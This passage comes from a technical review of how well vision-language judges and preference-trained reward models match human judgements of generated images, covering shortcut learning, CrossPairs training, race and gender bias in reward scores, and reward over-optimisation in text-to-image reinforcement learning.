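*Multimodal RewardBench 2* doesn't show how a model judge compares with an individual person, because its human agreement comes from filtered and corrected labels. PixelBench allows a fairer comparison. Hong and colleagues had 12 language-model configurations create pixel art for 100 tasks by writing drawing programs. Ten raters with professional art backgrounds then ranked the 12 works for each task from best to worst. A work's mean human rank is the average of its ten ranks.

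The judge, GPT-6 Astra, saw one work at a time and scored it with a whole number from 0 to 100. For each task, Hong and colleagues calculated Kendall's $\tau_b$ between the judge's 12 scores and the mean human ranks, reversing the signs of the ranks so that higher meant better in both lists. The average over tasks was the 0.557 already mentioned. They resampled the tasks with replacement 10,000 times, which gave a 95% interval of 0.520 to 0.593 for the average.

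Twelve works form 66 pairs. If ties are ignored, a $\tau$ of 0.557 means the judge puts about 51 pairs in the same order as the raters.

Hong and colleagues then left out one rater at a time and compared both that rater and the judge, GPT-6 Astra, with the average ranking of the other nine. The raters' agreement with the others ranged from 0.465 to 0.649 and averaged 0.578. GPT-6 Astra's was 0.554, higher than that of three of the ten raters. The model was therefore about as good as a typical rater at predicting the others' preferences.

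For most tasks, the judge and eight of the ten raters saw the same image from GPT-Image-2, which showed one way to fulfil the request. This shared reference may have increased their agreement, but adding it to the judge's instructions raised $\tau_b$ only from 0.544 to 0.557.

Results for two other judges show that a good leaderboard can reveal little about judgements of single works. In the table, the $\tau_b$ values for Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are GPT-6 Astra's result minus each model's reported shortfall.

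| Judge | Average $\tau_b$ within a task | Spearman correlation with the human leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.557 | 0.958 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 0.50 | 0.825 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about 0.41 | 0.958 |

On individual works, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agreed with the raters much less than GPT-6 Astra did, and less than any of the ten raters did. Its leaderboard still matched the human one as well as GPT-6 Astra's did.

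GPT-6 Astra was also one of the models being judged, and it ranked itself first. Nine of the ten raters and both other judges ranked it first too, so self-preference doesn't explain the result, though it could have widened the margin.

Agreement was also higher on larger canvases. GPT-6 Astra's $\tau_b$ was 0.697 on canvases larger than 64 pixels and 0.472 on those of 16 pixels or less. The raters agreed with one another less on the small canvases, where it is harder for one work to be clearly better than another. Most of the compared works came from different models, so agreement could be lower on several works by the same model.

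### Questions with a definite answer, and images that are about equal

VLM judges agree with people much more closely on narrow factual questions. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and human annotators reached the same pass-or-fail result in 348 of 365 cases (95.3%). On a subset of 117 questions, agreement was 68.4% when the judge answered directly and 91.5% when it first located the relevant evidence in the image. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which used yes-or-no checklists, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each agreed with the majority of five people about 85% of the time.

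Models' overall ratings can also match human ratings well if the images differ enough. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5's scores for 168 images had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.80 between humans.

Vision-language models match human judges least well when the images are similar. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three VLM judges compared how strongly two images expressed a value. The human majority answered "about the same" for 30 of 60 pairs, but the VLM majority did so for only five. When the human majority chose an image, the VLM majority chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases (73%). This is close to the best general models' accuracy in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which also left out pairs without a clear preference.

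The sample is small and the question unusual, but the result suggests that most accuracy figures leave out one kind of error. A judge can be right on every pair with a clear winner and still score two images differently when people consider them equal. GRPO then scales those differences up to full-sized advantages. Agreement among judges doesn't rule out this error. The three judges in this study agreed with one another 74% of the time, compared with 54% for the human annotators, because all three tended not to call images equal.

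### What drives the overall verdict

People and vision-language models can choose the same image for different reasons. For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images overall and on aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024 answered the same questions.

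People's overall preferences correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects. The models agreed best with people on whether those objects were present, where GPT-4o's judgements had a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with people's, compared with 0.34 for style. Unlike people's preferences, Claude's overall verdicts were closely related to the presence of objects. Both models' verdicts were related to aesthetics, as people's were, but GPT-4o's answers on the individual attributes were almost unrelated to one another.

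Part of this contrast may come from a halo effect. The same person answered all seven questions about a pair, and someone who likes a picture may rate everything about it more generously, which would make the attributes look more closely related in the human ratings than they are. Only one person rated each pair, so the study can't separate this effect from real connections between the attributes. If the contrast is real, a generator trained on Claude's overall verdict would learn to include every requested object, even when doing so worsens qualities that people care about more.

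Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested the models on simpler images made for the purpose. For anatomy, they rendered 3D human bodies, half of them with joints bent in impossible ways. A human evaluator classified 78.2% correctly, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4o and 52.0% for Claude, barely better than guessing. The models often misclassified running or kicking figures as impossible. GPT-4o scored 75.2% on judging whether objects were in the right position relative to each other, and the human evaluator scored 99%.

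Models have improved a great deal since then. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) tests judgements of geometric structure, sensory fidelity and world knowledge in AI-generated images. Gemini 3 Pro was 84.4% accurate overall and Claude Opus 4.5 was 81.3% accurate, while the best human result was 72.9%. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that current models can recognise impossible joints, but the near-random results from 2024 no longer describe VLMs in general.

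### Judging one criterion at a time

Developers who want separate rewards for separate qualities need a judge that can apply one criterion and ignore the others. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of written answers to questions about images. One answer might be more complete and the other more accurate, so the right choice depends on the criterion. Nine doctoral students labelled the pairs separately for each criterion. In 206 of the 299 open-ended examples, at least two criteria favoured different answers.

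The best model, o4-mini, was right on every criterion in only 32.8% of the open-ended examples and 53.2% of the reasoning examples. The open-ended score is low mostly because each example requires several correct judgements. The model was right on 69.7% of individual open-ended criteria, and each example had about 3.3 criteria on average. If its errors were independent, it would get everything right in about $0.697^{3.3}$, or 30%, of examples.

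Conflicts between criteria caused some extra errors. When two criteria favoured different answers, o4-mini judged both criteria correctly 43.1% of the time, compared with about $0.697^2$, or 49%, if its errors were independent. In roughly 35% of the open-ended examples with a conflict, it preferred the same answer on every criterion.

Training on overall preferences can make a judge more likely to favor the same answer on every criterion. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did this in 64% of the open-ended examples where the criteria conflicted. UnifiedReward and R1-Reward, two judges built on that model, did it in 84% and 54% respectively, so the effect depends on the training method. If a judge that tends to do this gave separate rewards for several criteria, those rewards would partly measure the same overall impression.

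Xiong and colleagues did not test generated images, but newer results on images also show that judging by a single criterion remains difficult. *VisionQ* (2026) had 21 judges compare image crops from computer-vision methods on one stated criterion. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 68.6%, against 32.2% for guessing. In a follow-up on a smaller set, it reached 80.9% on questions where two human raters both agreed with the answer key and 60.0% on the rest.

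### What a given accuracy is good enough for

Ranking generators requires the least accuracy. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B in 60% of comparisons, and the judge makes mistakes equally often in both directions. With accuracy $p$, the judge will prefer A in a share of

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$$

of the comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons it takes before a lead of this size stands out from chance at the usual 95% level.

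| Judge's accuracy | Judged win rate of A | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0% | about 100 |
| 80.2% (MJ1) | 56.0% | about 260 |
| 74.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 54.9% | about 400 |
| 64.1% (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 52.8% | about 1,200 |

Even a mediocre judge ranks two generators correctly given enough images, provided that its errors don't favour one of them. If they do, more images won't remove the bias. For example, if people prefer generator A's image to generator B's in 60% of pairs, a judge that is wrong on 35% of those pairs and on 10% of the pairs where people prefer B has an accuracy of 75%. But it gives A a win rate of only 43%, and so ranks the worse generator first.

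Picking one image depends on individual decisions, so errors can't average out. Hu and colleagues tested this with knockout tournaments among eight images. If a judge is right in 70.4% of comparisons and its errors are independent, the best image wins all three rounds about 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Selection can still be worthwhile because the winner will often be another good image. When GPT-5 chose among images from FLUX, the score on GenAI-Bench, a test of prompt alignment, rose from 73% to 79%.

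However, that improvement came from an automatic measure, which can make the same mistakes as the judge that selected the images. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared images chosen by a VLM from groups of 16 with images from a generator trained by reinforcement learning. Three VLM judges, including one from a different model family, accepted many of the faulty images that the selecting VLM had chosen. All three therefore gave the trained generator a smaller lead than human raters did.

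Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, used human ratings instead and found that the benefit depends on the judge. On 300 prompts about different cultures, a judge with four billion parameters chose barely better than random and worse than CLIP, while one with eight billion parameters did better than CLIP.

Training is the most demanding use of a judge, and even perfect accuracy on a benchmark of clear preferences would not show that a judge is safe for it. During training, the judge scores images from a single generator, many of which people may consider equally good, and it repeats its errors over thousands of updates. A moderately accurate judge can still be useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 70.5% accurate on text-to-image pairs, was the best-supported reward in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from different judges, and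 people's rankings of the results broadly, though not exactly, followed the judges' benchmark results. Accuracy can therefore help developers choose which judges to try, but they still need people to compare images from before and after training.

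## What preference-trained reward models score that people do not

Training a VLM on human choices makes its scores follow those choices more closely, but it can also make the scores depend on things that people care little about. One possible cause is that the reward model doesn't detect something people notice, such as a fourth dog when the prompt asked for three. Another is a shortcut in the training data. If the images people chose usually also had a polished style, the model can predict the choices from style and give little weight to the number of dogs. Or the model may reproduce its raters' judgements correctly, but the people who use the generator would judge differently.

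### Fixing the image and changing the prompt

An ordinary preference test compares two images made from one prompt. The images differ in content, style and technical quality at once, so a correct answer doesn't show which of these differences affected the scores. Su and colleagues therefore keep the image $x$ fixed and compare its scores for a correct description $c_w$ and an incorrect one $c_l$. The reward model is right if $r(x,c_w) > r(x,c_l)$. For a photograph of a mug to the left of a plate, the incorrect description might put the mug on the right. Both scores are for the same image, so its lighting, sharpness or beauty can't favour either description.

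Su and colleagues built such pairs from existing tests of visual understanding. Winoground uses captions that name the same things in different arrangements. SugarCrepe adds, replaces or swaps objects and attributes in a caption. WhatsUp and half of CVBench test positions, while CountBench and the other half of CVBench test counting. The table gives the average accuracy over all eight sets of pairs, three individual results, and the accuracy on ImageReward's test set of human choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

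| Scorer | Human choices | Visual understanding, average | Winoground | WhatsUp | CVBench, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not trained on preferences | 56.6% | 89.4% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

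The older reward models do little better than chance on positions and counting. HPSv3 does much better, but not as well as the VLM that Su and colleagues say it was trained from. Preference training appears to have raised accuracy in predicting human choices from 56.6% to 66.8% and lowered the visual understanding score from 89.4% to 76.5%. The largest loss, 23.5 points, is on captions that swap attributes between objects.

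The size of that loss is uncertain because Ma and colleagues say HPSv3 started from an older VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, so some of the gap may reflect improvements between the two versions. Su and colleagues' training runs are better evidence because they compare each VLM before and after training. Training on ImageReward's comparisons raised Qwen3-2B from 55.3% to 66.3% on human choices but lowered it from 85.4% to 78.4% on visual understanding. SmolVLM2, a small VLM with a different design, rose from 55.7% to 58.4% on human choices and fell from 76.1% to 69.4% on visual understanding.

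Holding the image fixed also causes a problem, because preference training leaves scores for different prompts free to shift relative to each other. Suppose a picture of two dogs scores 1.2 for "two dogs" and 0.9 for "three dogs", while a picture of three dogs scores 0.8 and 1.1. The reward model ranks the pictures correctly for both prompts. Adding 0.5 to every score for "three dogs" would not change those rankings, but the picture of two dogs would then fail the test, scoring 1.4 for the wrong description and 1.2 for the right one. Some of the measured loss may therefore be harmless to GRPO or best-of-n, which compare images within one prompt. Tests that keep the prompt fixed are needed to show how much of it matters.

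### How style alone can predict human choices

Su and colleagues explain the loss by splitting the score into two parts:

$$r(x,c) = r^x(x) + \tilde r(x,c)$$

The first part, $r^x(x)$, is the image's average score over all prompts, and covers whatever makes it score well regardless of the request. The second part, $\tilde r(x,c)$, is the remainder, which depends on how the image relates to this particular prompt. The usual training loss compares two images for one prompt:

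$$-\log \sigma\big([r^x(x_w) - r^x(x_l)] + [\tilde r(x_w,c) - \tilde r(x_l,c)]\big)$$

Training can reduce this loss by increasing either bracketed term. If the chosen image usually also looks better, giving better-looking images higher scores may be easier than learning to count.

For example, suppose that in 60% of pairs both images fit the prompt equally well, and people choose the better-looking one. In the other 40%, people choose the image that fits the prompt, which is also the better-looking one 70% of the time. A reward model that measured only looks and ignored the prompt would match people's choices in 88% of all pairs (60% + 28%), and in 70% of the pairs where people chose by fit to the prompt.

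Real datasets contain a shortcut of this kind. Ma and colleagues tested an aesthetic predictor that receives only the image. On the test set of HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, it predicted 76.8% of human choices, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward. It also slightly outperformed ImageReward on HPSv3's test set (59.9% to 58.6%), but did worse on ImageReward's own test set (57.4% to 65.1%). In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an image-only model partly on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. It predicted 65.0% of the human choices there, about the same as ImageReward (64.6%) but less than PickScore (74.8%). The prompt therefore contains useful information, and the strength of the shortcut varies between datasets.

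In HPSv3's training data, style may be an especially good predictor of which image raters preferred. Part of the data starts from 57,759 photographs that Ma and colleagues selected from the internet, keeping the top 10% in each category by an automatic aesthetic score. A VLM captioned the photographs, and generators made images from the captions. When such a photograph is compared with a generated image, the photograph is likely to look better and to match its own caption. A model could learn from these pairs to favour a polished photographic look and still predict the choices correctly. Ma and colleagues also discarded pairs on which raters did not clearly agree, which may have left a larger share of pairs with an obvious difference in quality.

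HPSv3's loss function, which allows for uncertainty in each score, doesn't address this problem. For normally distributed scores with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and spreads $s_1, s_2$, the preference probability is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \iint \sigma(r_1 - r_2)\,\mathcal N(r_1 \mid \mu_1, s_1)\,\mathcal N(r_2 \mid \mu_2, s_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

When one image's mean score is two points higher, a standard deviation of one point on each score lowers the predicted probability that this image is preferred from 0.88 to about 0.82. Including this uncertainty reduces the effect of doubtful labels, and it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points on four test sets. However, a wider spread would not discourage the model from using a stylistic shortcut, because the shortcut gives confident and mostly correct predictions.

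Su and colleagues saw the likely result when they trained generators on HPSv3. The images tended towards photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces, whatever the prompt. One prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, and the generator returned a photorealistic portrait on a black one. These are selected examples, but they fit the explanation because a person would immediately see that the portrait is not a logo.

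### Remedies that failed

A VLM might keep its existing ability to understand images if preference training changed the model less. Su and colleagues tried three ways of limiting the change, using Qwen3-2B and ImageReward's comparisons. Their standard method updated the last nine layers of the language model and left the image encoder unchanged.

- **Light fine-tuning.** They updated only the last four layers, or used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. Visual understanding improved slightly, preference accuracy fell, and none of the variants came close to the original VLM. Early checkpoints had even worse visual understanding than later ones, so simple overfitting doesn't explain the loss.
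- **Weight merging.** They averaged the original weights $\phi_{\text{base}}$ and the fine-tuned weights $\phi_{\text{ft}}$ in different proportions, $(1-\lambda)\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\phi_{\text{ft}}$. Preference accuracy was highest with no merging at all ($\lambda = 1$). Visual understanding was worse than a straight line between the two endpoints would predict, particularly for small $\lambda$. The merged models kept the fine-tuned scoring head, so a mismatch between the head and the older weights may have contributed.
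- **Calibration.** They removed the scoring head and used the VLM's probability of answering "Yes" as the score, training it on the same comparisons. This preserved most of the visual understanding but cost about two points of preference accuracy.

The formula may have limited calibration. It puts the difference between two "Yes" probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss. That difference can't exceed 1, so the model can't express a preference probability above $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, even for a pair on which everyone agrees. Training on the log-odds of "Yes" would remove this limit, but Su and colleagues don't report trying it.

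### CrossPairs

Su and colleagues' successful remedy changes the data. They add pairs with one image and two descriptions, which they call CrossPairs, to the ordinary comparisons. For these pairs the image-only part of the score cancels out, and the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\tilde r(x,c_w) - \tilde r(x,c_l)\big)$$

Training can reduce this loss only by separating the correct description from the incorrect one, so a general preference for attractive images doesn't help.

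Su and colleagues built the 37,444 pairs in CrossPairs from existing datasets, without new images or human ratings. They made most of the pairs by changing a correct caption: swapping the attributes of two objects, reversing relations such as left and right, or changing a count by one. CrossPairs made up 24% of the final training set, and ImageReward's comparisons made up the rest.

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-2B as a reward model with and without CrossPairs, keeping all other settings the same. They then used each version to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement-learning algorithm for image generators.

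| Measure | Without CrossPairs | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices, ImageReward's test set | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Human choices, Pick-a-Pic | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| Visual understanding, image fixed | 78.4% | 85.3% |
| Prompt alignment on MJ-Bench, prompt fixed | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| GenEval score of the trained generator | about 39% | 61.5% |

The two reward models predict human choices equally well overall, so that agreement did not predict which one would damage the generator's ability to follow prompts. GenEval uses an object detector to test whether an image matches its prompt. Without CrossPairs, the generator's GenEval score fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to about 39% after 50, while with CrossPairs it rose steadily.

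MJ-Bench avoids the problem with fixed-image tests because its pairs share a prompt, so offsets between prompts can't affect the result. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points on counting and 7.9 on position, two skills that CrossPairs target directly. It also rose by 6.9 points on actions, which they don't target directly. The reward model must therefore have learned more from CrossPairs than how to compare scores across prompts.

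However, training on one set of spatial captions doesn't guarantee better spatial understanding elsewhere. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 92.2% on WhatsUp but fell from 78.9% to 74.5% on CVBench's questions about position, where the original VLM scored 87.3%.

Some of the benefit comes from the added data and some from the pairing. Su and colleagues also trained a version on the same visual datasets in their ordinary question-and-answer form. It scored 82.2% on visual understanding, compared with 78.4% without this data and 85.3% with CrossPairs. Its preference accuracy was about one point lower than that of either other version.

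Best-of-n selection made less difference. The table shows GenEval scores when each reward model chose from 4 or 50 images by two fast generators.

| Reward model | SD-Turbo, n = 4 | SD-Turbo, n = 50 | FLUX.1-schnell, n = 4 | FLUX.1-schnell, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2B with CrossPairs | 55.4% | 64.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% |
| HPSv3 | 53.7% | 62.4% | 71.2% | 75.5% |
| CLIP | 54.0% | 57.3% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
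| PickScore | 53.0% | 60.0% | 70.1% | 71.6% |

On FLUX.1-schnell, selecting from 50 images instead of 4 improved results by only 1.5 points with PickScore, but by 6.3 with the CrossPairs model. Plain CLIP did about as well there as HPSv3, although it is much worse at predicting human choices. Across generators, the version without CrossPairs was usually only slightly worse than the full model, yet it failed in reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues report that their model beat the other reward models by an average of 4.0% in best-of-n selection and 5.5% after reinforcement learning.

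GenEval tests the same skills that CrossPairs teach, and it does not measure beauty. Su and colleagues used the automatic aesthetic predictor to check whether CrossPairs made images look worse. Stable Diffusion scored 6.42 whether it was trained with or without CrossPairs, but SANA, another generator, scored 6.41 with them and 6.50 without. The experiment is good evidence that CrossPairs prevent generators from getting worse at following prompts. Su and colleagues did not ask people to compare the trained generators' images, so it doesn't establish whether people like the resulting images better overall.

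### Lower scores for more detail

A reward model can also give too much weight to the prompt. Ba and colleagues argue that CLIP, BLIP and the reward models built on them give lower scores to images that contain more than the prompt mentions. They took 800 short prompts and had a language model add compatible style and detail. Six generators then made images from both versions. The table shows how the average scores changed for four of the generators with the more detailed prompts.

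| Generator | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.027 | −0.266 | −0.294 | +0.285 |
| SDXL | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.064 | +0.411 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | −0.022 | −0.083 | −0.097 | +0.301 |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.007 | −0.015 | −0.122 | +0.204 |

Ba and colleagues explain the drop by the amount of information in the image. They write $I(v;t)$ for the information that image $v$ shares with text $t$, and $I(v|t)$ for everything else in the image. They then approximate the CLIP score as

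$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t) + I(v|t)\big)}}$$

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image shares 3 of them and adds 5 of its own, which gives $3/\sqrt{4 \times 8}$, or 0.53. A richer image shares 3.5 and adds 12, which gives $3.5/\sqrt{4 \times 15.5}$, or 0.44. The richer image matches the prompt better but scores lower. The formula is an analogy with cosine similarity and does not follow from CLIP's training, so the measured drops are stronger evidence than the derivation.

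For the preference-trained models, those drops are small on the newer generators. In the Bradley-Terry model, even PickScore's drop of 0.122 on FLUX.1-dev corresponds to preferring the plainer image only about 53% of the time. A small but consistent penalty could still push a generator toward plainer images in GRPO, which rescales score differences. But after training on ImageReward, Zhang and colleagues' generators filled their images with too much detail. Penalizing the detail added by a careful prompt evidently doesn't stop a generator from learning to add other kinds of detail that raise the score.

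Ba and colleagues' evidence that people prefer the richer images is also indirect. To train their own reward models, they combined human-rated pairs from Pick-a-Pic with 360,000 images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from detailed prompts. They assumed that these new images were the best. Their models ranked the new images first every time, perhaps because they had learned to recognise the newer generator. On pairs that people had judged, their models agreed with people about 65% of the time, ten percentage points less than PickScore did.

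Their user study is more convincing. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts from versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo trained on different rewards. The version trained on the image-only reward model won 70.9% of comparisons with the original generator and 61.7% with the version trained on PickScore. People therefore preferred images from a generator whose reward doesn't penalise extra detail, though this reward also differed from PickScore in other ways.

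Another approach is to adjust the score to the model that generated the image. HPSv3++, the successor to HPSv3, estimates that model's capability from the image and also takes the stage of reinforcement learning as input. This is meant to keep scores comparable as the images improve.

### Race and gender

If a prompt doesn't specify a person's race or gender, a score for image quality should not depend on either. In April 2026, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues at Princeton and Harvard tested this in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They used PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP and VQAScore to score matched images of people who differed mainly in apparent race and gender. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image shows the prompt.

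Scores were standardised within each prompt, and linear regression was used to estimate the effects of race, gender and their combination. The images in each matched set were also ranked. On average, HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so a positive stereotype in the prompt can't explain the result. VQAScore favoured images of White people for positive descriptions but ranked them lower for negative ones.

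The largest effects of gender involved occupations. On one set of matched faces, an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation. The reward models tended to give higher scores when the person's gender matched the majority in that occupation in the United States. However, men also scored higher for many majority-female occupations, while women did not score higher for majority-male ones. The gaps were smaller in images with uniforms and workplaces, which give the model other evidence of the occupation. The matched images sometimes also differed in details such as earrings or background, so small effects may not be due to gender.

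Abdel Magid and colleagues then tested how optimising for these scores changes a generator's output. They used ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the starting noise to raise the image's score. For prompts such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", they searched for starting noise that produced people of different apparent races and genders. They classified the people's apparent race and gender again after 100 steps of optimisation.

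| Reward | Black people reclassified as White | Asian people reclassified as White | Latino people reclassified as White | Women reclassified as men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 86.1% | 93.2% | 88.5% | 16.2% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 64.1% | 38.6% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 35.9% | 25.8% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.7% | 15.6% | 38.5% | 8.3% |
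| Neutral baseline | 10.4% | 15.0% | 33.3% | 8.8% |

The neutral baseline rewards a property of the image's fine detail and uses no training data. With it, some people in the images still change appearance, simply because the noise changes. HPSv2 and ImageReward cause far more of these changes. When Abdel Magid and colleagues minimised the HPSv2 score instead, only 23.6% of the Black people in the images became White, so the effect depends on whether the score is maximised or minimised.

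HPSv2 and PickScore both started from CLIP, but only HPSv2 had this strong effect. This suggests that preference data contributed to it, although the optimisation also weighted the two scores differently. The classifier adds further uncertainty because it measures resemblance rather than identity, comparing each generated face with CLIP's average representation of real people who reported their own race and gender.

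PickScore had a different bias. For prompts such as "full body photo of a female person eating a pizza", optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier labelled as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work. The share rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. This may partly reflect the interests of the web-app users whose choices trained PickScore, but the audit doesn't trace the effect to particular training examples.

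ReNO shows which changes raise a score, but not how far training would move a generator's weights in the same direction. ReFL and DRaFT use the same kind of gradient to update the weights, so the risk carries over in principle. The audit also didn't ask people to rate the images before and after optimisation. The scores are not neutral in the way most users would probably expect, but the original raters may have shared some of these preferences. The link to occupations looks more like a shortcut than a preference the raters held, with a typical image of a nurse scored as a better one.

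### Whose judgements the scores represent

Selecting raters for consistency can also select them for taste. Before annotators could work on HPSv3's data, Ma and colleagues required them to match professional artists' judgements on at least 16 of 20 image pairs. A person who agrees with the artists on 90% of such pairs would pass about 96% of the time, while someone who agrees on 65% would pass about 12% of the time. The test screens out careless raters, but it can't distinguish them from careful people with different preferences. High agreement among the remaining raters is therefore weak evidence that they represent the generator's users.

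Ratings from another population can reveal a gap between reward models and human judgement. In *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026) compared four reward models with human ratings of images from SEA-VL, a collection about Southeast Asian cultures. They sampled 500 pairs of images with different average human ratings and checked how often each model gave a higher score to the image people rated higher.

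| Reward model | Agreement with human ratings | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 38.4% | 34–43% |
| ImageReward | 39.4% | 35–44% |
| UnifiedReward | 44.2% | 40–49% |
| VisionReward-Image | 46.6% | 42–51% |

HPSv2 and ImageReward did clearly worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so they tended to give higher scores to the images that people had rated lower. UnifiedReward's result is harder to interpret because, as Su and colleagues note, it gives single images only whole-number ratings, and any ties would have counted as disagreement here.

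Cultural differences in taste are only one possible explanation. Cahyawijaya and colleagues sampled the pairs at random, so most pairs probably showed different subjects. Scores for different prompts aren't necessarily comparable, so a reward model could do badly on such pairs even if it ranked images of the same subject well. The reward models may also have seen too few Southeast Asian foods, clothes and buildings to recognise them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need people inside and outside the region to rate several images of the same subject.

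Cahyawijaya and colleagues still used UnifiedReward to filter their fine-tuning images, because it ran faster than VisionReward-Image. They kept images that scored at least 3. The fine-tuned models improved by 5% to 15% on measures of cultural relevance, although the filter may have removed some of the images that local raters liked best.

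## What happens when a generator is trained on one reward

A bias in a reward model does the most damage when training can amplify it over thousands of updates. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* studies this by training copies of one generator on different rewards and tracking eight automatic scores as they train. The generator is Janus-Pro, an open autoregressive model from early 2025, available with one billion or seven billion parameters.

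### Scores that rise and scores that fall

The researchers trained the generator separately on three rewards. HPS, their name for HPSv2, represents human preference. Grounding DINO is an object detector that searches an image for whatever a text names, and is different from the DINO network that compares subjects' identities. ORM is a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with the detector. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the HPS run's scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

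Besides the three rewards themselves, the researchers tracked the aesthetic predictor, PickScore, VQAScore, UnifiedReward and DeQA, a VLM fine-tuned to rate image quality.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic predictor | Detector, ORM |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, aesthetic predictor, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic predictor, DeQA |
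| HPS and detector | Smaller, steadier gains | No clear drop reported |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent upward trend in any run. With the larger Janus-Pro, training on the detector's reward raised the ORM score too, which also depends on recognising objects.

A fall in another score doesn't necessarily mean the images got worse. For example, HPS may give a low score to a plain picture that matches its prompt perfectly. PickScore's failure to rise when the generator was trained on HPS is better evidence about image quality, because both models started from CLIP and both predict which of two images people will choose. If training on HPS had produced images that people clearly preferred, PickScore would probably have risen too.

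Other generators show the same trade-off between appearance and alignment. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone. After 400 steps, its CLIP score was 7.3% higher and its HPS score 2.8% lower.

Gains on some rewards carry over to other scorers much better than gains on others. In *MEND* (2026), which used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on the aesthetic predictor raised its score from 5.2 to 9.7, while every other evaluator's score collapsed. Training on PickScore raised other scores too, including HPSv3 and ImageReward, as the table shows.

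| Updates on PickScore | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.62 | −6.58 | −0.49 | 0.568 |
| 50 | 23.15 | 2.93 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| 200 | 23.78 | 3.34 | 1.04 | 0.238 |

The first 50 updates produced 80% of the gain in PickScore, 96% of the gain in HPSv3, and most of the loss of diversity. Stopping there would have kept nearly all of the improvement measured by a reward model other than the one used in training. When HPSv2.1 was the reward, continuing from 100 to 200 updates raised HPSv2.1 further but lowered HPSv3.

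### How the images changed

Janus-Pro trained on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours. With more training, the pictures became over-saturated and unrealistic, and objects lost their shape or their place in the scene. Adding the detector as a second reward did not remove the unnatural colours.

The generators trained on the detector or ORM made simpler scenes, with the requested objects in the centre and little around them. These images matched their prompts better but were less varied and less realistic. An interesting background doesn't raise a detector's score, and objects are presumably easier to find without one.

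Malformed structures appeared under all four reward settings. Examples include bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines and a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably measures whether an object is put together correctly. For example, a detector can still find a tennis racket with a twisted frame.

### A test on clean and malformed images

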